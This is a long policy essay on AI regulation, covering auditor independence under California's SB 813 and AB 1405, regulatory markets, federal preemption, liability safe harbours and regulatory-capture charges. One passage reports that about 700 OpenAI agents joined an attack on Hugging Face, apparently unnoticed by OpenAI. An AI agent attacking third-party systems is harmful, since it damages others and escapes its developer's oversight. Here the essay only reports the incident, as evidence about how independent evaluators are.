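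AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. An auditor can't negotiate for a job with a client during an audit, or audit a company if a financial or personal connection would be expected to impair its independence. Anyone can report misconduct through the registry, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

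An earlier version also banned auditors from working for a client within 12 months of finishing an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final law includes only the ban on job-seeking during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join an AI company next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and a 12-month ban would have made joining that soon much harder.

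The table compares the California laws with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who needs an audit?** | Highly polluting plants | The same plants | No developer, under SB 813 |
| **Who selects the auditor?** | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| **Who pays?** | The plant | A central pool | The developer, whatever the result |
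| **Who licenses auditors?** | The state regulator | The state regulator | A state agency |
| **Who re-checks the work?** | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers, for 20 per cent of readings | Nobody is required to |

California's approach to selecting, paying and re-checking auditors is much closer to the one that failed in Gujarat than to the one that worked. The system may still be useful preparation for compulsory audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards infrastructure for future audit requirements. If California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have a list of auditors and could assign them to developers itself.

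### Which companies supported the laws?

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an AI policy group, as the bill's source. Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*.

OpenAI was more favourable. SB 813 and AB 1405 were almost certainly two of the four California bills it backed in September 2026. But the legislature had finished with SB 813 on 30 August, so OpenAI's support came too late to change the bill's contents. Since neither law requires OpenAI to hire an auditor, its support is weak evidence that it would accept an auditor it couldn't choose.

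OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked Congress for compulsory outside assessments, which would be a bigger concession. Their proposals would be stronger if the government also chose the assessor. Demis Hassabis's plan for a testing body funded by the whole industry comes closer to Gujarat's central pool, because no single developer could cut off the body's income. The industry could still collectively press it to be lenient, so the plan would depend heavily on close government oversight.

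### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could see problems during training that a company might never mention to an outside auditor.

It would also make the evaluator more dependent on the company. Even if a charity pays the evaluator's salary, the company controls the access that makes the job possible. Three terms of the arrangement are particularly important:

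- **Access:** an evaluator who sees only finished test results can't tell whether the company left anything out.
- **Publication:** if the company can veto a report, the public will mostly read favourable ones.
- **Termination:** if the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, it has the same power over the evaluator as a client who can hire someone else.

Under a voluntary pledge, the company decides all three unless it signs a contract that says otherwise. To show it is serious, a company could give an outside body the right to appoint the evaluator, and let the evaluator publish without the company's permission, with redactions only for security.

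Close contact may also affect an evaluator's judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. Their own results are more encouraging, since Gujarat's auditors became much more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator might share an office with the company's staff for months.

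An evaluator's published findings give some indication of its independence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator that only wanted to please OpenAI would probably not have published this. But the attack was already public and OpenAI released its own report on the same day, so METR's report is fairly weak evidence of independence. A damaging report on something the company had hoped to keep private would be stronger evidence.

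### Paying evaluators to be vigilant

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious system called regulatory markets. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) describes how it would work. The government sets targets for safety and licenses private regulators to enforce them. Every AI company has to hire one of these regulators, which might be able to fine the company or revoke its licence. The regulators compete for clients, and the hope is that they will invent better and cheaper ways to test AI systems than a government agency would.

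This competition could also reward leniency, so Bova and colleagues use a mathematical model to study how the government should pay the regulators. In the model, each regulator chooses to be careful or careless. A careful regulator spends 1 unit more on staff and tools and detects an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while a careless one never does. Companies can see whether their regulator is careful before they decide how safe to be. Over time, both regulators and companies copy the strategies that earn the most.

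The government can pay regulators in two ways. Under "bounty incentives", a regulator gets 1.2 units when it catches an unsafe company. Under "vigilant incentives", every regulator gets 1.2 units but has to return the money if it misses unsafe behaviour. The table shows what a regulator earns if companies are safe only when their regulator is careful.

| | Bounty incentives | Vigilant incentives |
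|---|---|---|
| **Careful regulator** | −1 | 0.2 |
| **Careless regulator** | 0 | 0 |

Bounties fail because a careful regulator deters companies from unsafe behaviour and then has no violations to catch. It has paid for staff and tools but earns no bounty, so it becomes careless. The companies then become unsafe again. Vigilant incentives instead pay the regulator for deterring unsafe behaviour. A careful regulator keeps its payment of 1.2 units and is 0.2 ahead after costs, while a careless one has to return the payment.

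Vigilant incentives don't work perfectly even in the model. If companies get used to being safe whatever their regulator does, a careful regulator still earns 0.2, but a careless one earns 1.2 because there are no unsafe companies for it to miss. Regulators then grow complacent, and some companies eventually start taking risks again.

Gujarat's bonuses similarly rewarded auditors for matching the engineers' readings, so an auditor who correctly reported a clean plant could earn as much as one who exposed a dirty one.

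Bova and colleagues also compare regulatory markets with a government agency that detects unsafe companies equally well. The agency deters more unsafe behaviour, but it slows companies down when risks are low enough that society would benefit from faster progress. Bova and colleagues therefore prefer regulatory markets when the level of risk is uncertain. However, they add that overregulation is not an important concern if AI could do enough harm to people outside the companies. Their argument for private regulators is therefore weakest for the catastrophic risks that frontier safety laws mainly address.

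The model assumes that the government can force every company to hire a regulator, which California has chosen not to do. It also assumes that the government can find out about unsafe behaviour that the regulator missed, since otherwise it wouldn't know when to take its money back. This may be difficult in practice, since even OpenAI allegedly failed to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. But the government might only need to re-check a random sample, as in Gujarat.

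The model also leaves out regulatory capture. Bova and colleagues expect that companies would pay more to regulators they think will evaluate them favourably, and they warn that the rewards for being first to market could outweigh anything the government offers. In the example above, a careful regulator is only 0.2 units better off than a careless one, so a company could undo the scheme by offering slightly more than that. People who move between companies and regulators may also come to share a self-serving view of the risks. Bova and colleagues think captured regulation may be worse than none, because it could discourage the government from acting when it most needs to.

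Supporters of private regulation argue that capture is less likely with many private regulators, since even a powerful company would find it hard to collude with most of them. But a company that can choose its regulator only needs to find one that is lenient. Assigning regulators at random would solve this problem but would also remove the competition for clients that is supposed to make private regulators innovate.

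## What do companies want in return for accepting rules?

In many proposals for AI regulation, companies accept federal duties, such as testing their models and reporting incidents, in return for relief from something they dislike more. Usually this is state law, which Congress can override through preemption, and sometimes the risk of lawsuits. A proposal with strict duties can therefore still leave the public with less protection.

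### Floors and ceilings

Congress can override state law with a federal floor, which sets a minimum but lets states be stricter, or with a federal ceiling, which replaces stricter state laws as well.

Suppose one could score safety rules for strictness from 0 to 10. California's rules score 6, New York's score 5 and the other states have no such rules. Congress then passes a law that scores 3.

| | California | New York | Other states |
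|---|---|---|---|
| **No federal law** | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| **Federal floor of 3** | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| **Federal ceiling of 3** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The floor helps the other states without weakening protection in California or New York. For frontier models, the ceiling may well hurt every state, including those it seems to help, because a developer trains a model once and sells it across the country. If it tests the model carefully to satisfy California, people in Texas benefit from the same tests. California's standard of 6 then protects everyone, and a federal ceiling of 3 halves that protection. On this reasoning, a ceiling is better than no federal law only if it is stricter than the strictest state law. A ceiling also prevents states from tightening their rules after an accident.

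One law can be stronger than another in some ways and weaker in others. A federal law might require better tests than California does but weaker incident reports, and a federal agency might enforce a weaker rule more effectively than California enforces a stricter one. A federal ceiling can therefore be a good bargain, depending on its details. A federal floor can't directly remove any state protection, though states might lose interest in legislating once Congress had acted.

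### The campaign for preemption

In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. It suggested that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", for instance by letting officials learn about their models' capabilities and risks. In exchange, the government would give companies relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Companies that took part would get "liability protections", including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a bill Governor Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

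Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, put it more bluntly in an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025), saying that part of the incentive for cooperating should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". OpenAI named no safety standard that a participating company would have to meet, so the proposal came close to replacing state rules with no safety requirements at all. Just Security lists preemption of state laws among the common themes of that month's submissions to the White House, though not every large developer necessarily asked for it.

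Congress soon considered something simpler, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans had put in a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). House Republicans considered trying again that November, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). This time they wanted to use the annual defence bill, which Congress can't easily refuse to pass. A few days after the attempt began, nobody had published the text of the proposed provision (Bullock, 2025, *AI Federalism*). Congress did not enact a moratorium.

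President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that a president can't eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). OpenAI had made much the same point in a footnote to its submission, where it said that preemption would require an act of Congress.

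In January 2026, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, a coalition letter published by Americans for Prosperity, asked Congress to suspend certain state AI laws while it developed a lasting national framework. Companies would have been relieved of those state laws before Congress had decided what federal rules they must follow. On 20 March, the White House published its own legislative framework, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

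States can also weaken their laws under pressure, even without preemption. xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law in court, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that relies on notices. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. It's unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the change. Still, xAI's decision to sue is better evidence of what the company wants than Elon Musk's personal support for SB 1047.

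The next proposal in Congress offered the public something in return. A draft House bill of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. A month of violations could have cost a company about $30 million, far more than SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards. But Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would become a "federal ceiling" and stop states from responding to new harms.

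### What OpenAI offered in 2026

OpenAI offered much more in June 2026 than it had the year before. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require developers to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, hire an outside auditor every year, report incidents and secure their unreleased models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would test the most capable models before release. With this framework in place, Congress would override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States would keep control of other matters, such as protecting children. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi thought this could be an acceptable deal in principle if the details were good.

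Many of the details are missing. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, goes through the blueprint provision by provision and asks what each would need in order to work. Khan finds that OpenAI specified preemption far more fully than the federal system that is meant to replace state law. The blueprint leaves Congress or CAISI to settle:

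- how to measure loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development;
- what counts as a "severe risk", although the duties to evaluate models, protect whistleblowers and accept liability all depend on the term;
- which incidents developers must report (Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled what it covers);
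- who is qualified to audit a frontier developer;
- how careful a developer must be to avoid liability, and who may sue it.

Khan's main worry is that state laws could be preempted before federal tests are ready. Congress can preempt state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI may need years to develop reliable tests, and developers might face neither in the meantime. OpenAI wanted preemption only with a comprehensive framework in place. But it also wanted CAISI's tests to become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and it gave no date for this. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the tests are running. OpenAI would give up little by agreeing to that if it expects CAISI to be ready soon.

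CAISI would also have limited power once it was ready. It could recommend changes to a model but couldn't block the model's release. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the system would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

Still, the federal tests and yearly audits would go beyond anything in SB 53. If Congress filled the gaps well, the public might be better protected than it is under current state laws. The public would mainly lose the chance that a state might later pass a stricter law, such as one letting officials block a dangerous model.

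### Protection from lawsuits

Americans who sue over injuries usually rely on state law, so a broad preemption clause can also protect companies from these lawsuits. Some bills offer this protection directly, through a safe harbour for companies that follow a specified procedure. The early version of California's SB 813 offered civil immunity in this way.

The most generous proposal was Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model itself that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it

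1. did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
2. had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
3. had published a transparency report when it released the model.

The developer would write the protocol, so it could earn immunity by keeping promises it had made easy to keep. The bill would also treat a developer with a similar protocol as compliant if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's code of practice or signed a suitable testing agreement with a federal agency. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked California for nearly the same provision.

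Because of this threshold, the bill removed liability only for the disasters that frontier safety laws are supposed to prevent. A developer whose careless work led to 99 deaths would face ordinary lawsuits, but could be immune if there were one more death.

OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). OpenAI said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the law typically doesn't consider a company's state of mind when the activity is highly dangerous, so a test of intent or recklessness sets a very low bar. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible".

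Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is better evidence of its motives than most endorsements are, because the bill would have protected Anthropic too. But legal experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic gave up little by opposing it. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which required safety and child protection plans, set up incident reporting, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. This liability would cost companies with many young users the most, so we can't call Anthropic's support a sacrifice without knowing how many it has.

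SB 3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois legislators passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits from 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315 or the comparable laws in California and New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Victims who want compensation therefore have to rely on the general law that SB 3444 would have overridden.

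OpenAI's June blueprint said that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors", less than two months after OpenAI backed SB 3444. The company could argue that SB 3444 wasn't a blanket safe harbor because the bill had conditions, or it may have changed its mind. Khan calls the blueprint's wording a stance rather than a standard, since it doesn't say whether following the federal rules would itself protect a developer.

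### What liability can and can't do

Liability is harder to evade than a duty to report, because a vague document doesn't protect a company from a lawsuit. After the harm, a court decides whether the company was careful enough, using a standard the company can't revise in advance. Victims' lawyers can demand internal records, and damages grow with the harm, whereas SB 53's fines are capped.

But liability works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $1 billion of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But a developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected losses by only $100 million. If the victims have an even chance of winning in court, the reduction falls to $50 million. A developer that cared only about profit wouldn't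 buy the safeguard. With full immunity, it would have no legal reason to buy even one that cost $1 million.

Victims might lose because causation is hard to prove. Someone who builds a biological weapon may have used several models as well as textbooks and his own training, and the victims would have to show that one developer's model made a difference. Causation should be easier to prove when an AI agent acts by itself and leaves records of what it did.

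Some harms, such as deaths, are also too large for compensation to mean much. Khan notes that liability doesn't undo a loss of control or a weapons attack. Liability is therefore a poor substitute for tests before release. It is more useful as a supplement, because it gives developers a reason to look for dangers that officials didn't think to test for.

### The case for a single national rule

The companies' best-known argument is that state laws can conflict. Matt Schruers runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta among others. He said on a panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while limiting their use of the personal data needed to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses,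 which may withdraw from some states.

Differences between state laws are a real problem for companies that offer consumer services, but less of a problem in frontier safety. OpenAI's blueprint says the laws in California, New York and Illinois "share common requirements", and SB 53 exempts small businesses from its heaviest duties. The companies may reasonably worry that future state laws will differ more. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warns of "policy creep", but also says that states could create a national standard in practice by copying each other's laws.

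Lehane's argument about national security is stronger. Federal experts have access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and no state can match this. He also argues that a patchwork of rules would delay access to advanced models for people who defend against attacks. But the need for federal expertise is mainly a reason for federal testing. It doesn't explain why California should stop requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks.

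In November 2025, CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the other $39 billion would come from cheaper government contracts. S&P Global (2025) reports that the estimate assumes a ten-year pause in state rules.

To estimate the smaller part, CCIA starts with its own finding that workers who use AI are 15 per cent more productive on average. It calculates that if uniform rules raised adoption in professional services by 20 per cent, productivity would rise by 3 per cent (15 per cent of 20 per cent). The government is expected to spend $1.3 trillion on such services over the decade, and 3 per cent of that is $39 billion.

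The estimate depends on the 20 per cent figure, which CCIA assumes rather than derives from the effects of any state law. The arithmetic also works only if an extra 20 per cent of all workers start using AI. If 40 per cent already used it and their number grew by a fifth, the increase would be only 8 per cent of the workforce, and the saving would be about $16 billion.

The tax estimate seems even less certain. In another CCIA analysis, Wagener, the group's chief economist, put the extra tax revenue at up to $204 billion and the total at up to $269 billion, less than half the $600 billion that CCIA publicised in November. Both analyses cover state AI rules in general, but laws like SB 53 bind only a handful of developers and probably have little effect on whether an accounting firm adopts AI. The $600 billion is therefore not a good estimate of what frontier safety laws cost. A fiscal estimate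 also leaves out the harm that these laws might prevent.

### How the states reply

State legislators answer that they acted because Congress hadn't. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican and former Google salesman, proposed a frontier safety law that passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). No federal law took its place.

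Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter in June against the three-year preemption in the House draft. They predicted that technology companies would use it in court to get other state laws struck down. The draft would have exempted laws on the use of AI, but companies and states could easily disagree about whether a rule concerned a model's use or its development. Fiefia also thought three years was much too long for such a fast-moving technology. But he agreed that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he and the companies are closer on frontier safety than on child protection or fraud.

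On the same panel as Schruers, Butler suggested a compromise in which Congress would find the strongest protections in state law and match them nationally, and courts would settle any remaining direct contradictions. This would give companies a more consistent standard without weakening the rules. A company that objects only to inconsistency should be willing to accept it, but not one that thinks California's or New York's rules are too strict.

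Companies may soon be offered less in return for accepting rules. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Companies would then take on federal duties and still have to follow stricter state laws. If a developer supported that bill when it was close to passing, that would be good evidence that the developer wants the duties for their own sake. Opposition would be harder to interpret, because a developer might sincerely want strict rules but only one set of them.

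## Do safety rules protect the largest companies from competition?

A developer might also support strict rules because they would hurt its competitors more than itself. Investors and researchers have accused the leading AI companies of this since 2023.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Yandle's idea of bootleggers and Baptists to compare calls for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition, which united sincere moralists with criminals who expected to get rich (Fortune, 2023). In a June 2023 essay, he wrote that big AI companies should not get a protected cartel "insulated from market competition due to incorrect claims of AI risk", according to The Decoder.

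On 29 October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to DailyAI. He feared that regulation would wipe out open-source AI and leave a few companies in control of what people read and see. The next day Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that some large companies would rather not compete with open source and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", according to LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*.

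On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). By August 2026 he was objecting to "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, according to Fortune (2026).

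These critics have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and LeCun's employer gave its models away. They claim that small companies can't afford to comply and that developers of open-weight models can't comply however much they spend.

### What a $20 million rule costs

The lawyers, security staff and outside audits that a safety rule requires are, like testing, largely fixed costs. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the people they would need to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would have a much harder time.

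Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. The figure is invented, but the pattern would be similar for any fixed cost.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if the rule starts at $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| **$50 billion** | 0.04% of revenue | 0.04% of revenue |
| **$600 million** | 3.3% of revenue | 3.3% of revenue |
| **$40 million** | 50% of revenue | Nothing |

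Without an exemption, the rule would probably ruin the smallest company and barely affect the largest. If companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt, the smallest pays nothing to comply and so gains an advantage over the largest.

In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that SB 53 completely exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. He slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller frontier developers must still publish a transparency report, but the expensive duties fall only on large developers. The simplest version of the charge that safety rules protect the largest companies is therefore wrong about SB 53.

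Compliance is also a small part of what it costs to compete at the frontier. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, the rule in the example would add another 2 per cent. The cost of computing power keeps out far more newcomers than the rule would. Amodei argues that AI tends to concentrate power for this reason, whatever the regulations are. He has an interest in making that argument, but the figures support it.

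### What an exemption doesn't solve

Companies just above the threshold have the most reason to complain. Suppose a developer keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar it earns and must spend $20 million a year on compliance once its revenue reaches $500 million. It would then need about $67 million in further revenue to be as well off as before. It might put off growing, or sell itself to a larger company that already complies. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

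A threshold's reach can also change. Start-ups that opposed SB 1047 were mostly exempt from it, but they may have worried that a later legislature would include them. A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, even if nobody amends the law, so there is good reason to combine it with a revenue threshold, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties. Critics can't fairly hold a future amendment against the present law, but they can ask who would have the power to make it.

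Customers may hold exempt companies to the rule anyway. A bank that buys an audited model from OpenAI may want a similar audit from a start-up. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts advises companies that depend on AI tools to discuss safety testing and incident reports with their suppliers, because it expects these topics to shape future contracts. A start-up that sells to hospitals or banks might then pay for much of the $20 million programme without any legal duty, though it could negotiate with customers, and some wouldn't ask for these measures.

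The example also leaves out waiting time. If a regulator takes three months to approve a model, a large developer can keep selling its older models in the meantime, but a start-up with only one product has nothing to sell. The queue Sacks describes is therefore a more serious objection to licensing than to a disclosure law like SB 53, which doesn't make anyone wait. An exemption solves this problem too, except for well-funded start-ups large enough to need approval.

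### Open-weight developers

A revenue threshold helps open-weight developers less, because their difficulty in complying may not be financial. A developer that has published a model's weights can't switch off other people's copies, so a law that requires it to be able to shut down every copy effectively bans releasing weights, even for a company that could pay any fine.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because the developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. He is right about the technology, but Anthropic also sells access to closed models, and a free substitute limits what it can charge. The safety argument supports restricting open-weight models, and Stigler's theory about substitutes predicts that Anthropic would favor the same policy.

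The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for generic medicines. The comparison explains the motive well but not the risk. A generic pill does what the original does, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals. A regulator would therefore have good reason to test such a model after removing its safeguards, and some models that would pass as closed products would fail.

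One way to tell a safety rule from a protectionist one is to check whether it depends on what the model can do. Amodei says he supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier, which would exempt most of them. A rule that restricted every open-weight model, including weak ones, would greatly help companies that sell closed models while adding little safety.

Open-weight models can also be restricted indirectly. OpenAI has warned about distillation, in which one company trains its model on another's outputs. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as intellectual property theft could lead to restrictions even on open-weight models made without it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, feared that researchers would lose access to all Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that progress in Chinese models was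 "not an argument against openness" and that the United States needed a national framework, but the company has not explained how open-weight models would fit into it.

### What happened after privacy and tobacco laws

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives the best evidence that a well-meant rule can help large companies. It took effect in May 2018 and covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement.

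One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites used 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU, and they were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. Concentration among the vendors, measured by the sum of their squared market shares, rose by 17 per cent, and Google and Facebook gained most. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely.

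The vendors in the GDPR study lost business because of their customers' decisions. A website could be liable for what its vendors did with visitors' data, so it had reason to prefer companies it knew. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might do the same. The study is therefore more relevant to customers' demands than to the direct cost of compliance, and exempting companies below a revenue threshold wouldn't necessarily stop them from losing business.

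Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied newcomers directly in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps left after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their economic model implies that in the long run consumers lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. That estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions and leaves out any gains in privacy.

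Frontier safety laws differ from the GDPR in who has to comply. The GDPR had no general exemption for small developers, and app developers are often one or two people. SB 53 binds a few companies that can afford enormous training runs, so it is very unlikely to cause a fall in entry as large as the one in the app store. Such a fall would be a real danger if a law extended similar duties to everyone who builds on a frontier model.

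The American tobacco law of 2009, which gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes, is a closer match for the accusation against Anthropic. Philip Morris, which sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States, supported it alongside public health groups. Its main competitors, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed it, and critics in the industry called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The critics had a point, because the law restricted advertising, which smaller brands needed more than Marlboro did, and made new products go through a federal review that products already on sale in early 2007 could largely avoid.

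Philip Morris had a clear commercial interest in the law, but the health groups were not wrong to support it, because it also let the government restrict marketing to children and ban most flavoured cigarettes. The case is a reason to check AI bills for clauses that exempt existing products. Such a clause would help AI developers less, because they replace their models within months, while Marlboro has sold for decades.

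### Is there direct evidence for AI?

The available estimates of what it costs to comply with AI rules are poor. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two figures for the EU's AI Act, up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17 per cent on top of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the 17 per cent to a study from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the final law. Both figures are upper limits, and the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems differ greatly from SB 53's duties for frontier developers.

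If the €400,000 figure were right, it would be a fifth of revenue for a start-up that earned €2 million and less than a thousandth for a company that earned €500 million. This illustrates the fixed-cost argument but doesn't show how much SB 53 costs any company.

Share prices could in principle show whether investors expect a law to protect the leading AI companies. If investors had thought SB 1047 would entrench Google, its shares should have risen when the bill advanced and fallen when Newsom vetoed it. But Google and Microsoft earn most of their money outside AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in 2024, so even a careful study of share prices would reveal little. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 makes a better test possible the next time a bill comes close to passing.

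Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, as did the start-up investors it would supposedly have harmed. If safety rules protected the largest developers, these companies should have welcomed the bill. Their opposition counts against the idea that large companies want any safety rule they can get. They may still want licensing requirements, which could keep out newcomers, most of whom SB 1047 exempted.

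Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed over a Massachusetts bill in July 2026. Anthropic had endorsed a version with independent tests every six months and penalties for companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version with neither, according to Axios. Both companies could pay the fixed cost of frequent tests far more easily than a start-up could, so the version with tests would have suited OpenAI better if it had mainly wanted to burden small rivals.

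The accusation that large companies support safety rules to limit competition fits Meta poorly. Meta is far above every proposed threshold and can afford any audit, yet it fought SB 1047 because it feared the bill would end the release of open weights. Companies were already split over open weights in 2023, when The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* reported that technology leaders were lobbying for rules that favoured them but disagreed about which rules they wanted. A company's business model therefore seems to predict its position better than its size does.

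Even that division is not clear-cut. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, got Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open weights (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)). Nvidia's interest is obvious, since it sells chips to people who run open models. OpenAI's is less obvious. It has released an open-weight model, but it mostly sells closed ones, and two days earlier Axios had described it as Anthropic's ally in warning about open models. Among leading developers, Anthropic has the clearest commercial interest in restricting open weights, so its proposals on that subject deserve the closest reading.

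### Should competitors be allowed to slow down together?

The charge that AI companies are forming a cartel is most plausible when they ask permission to coordinate. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier developers pace their work together, and Altman and Musk supported him the same day. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption to allow this. Sacks replied: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Townhall quotes him in a column whose author says Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it.

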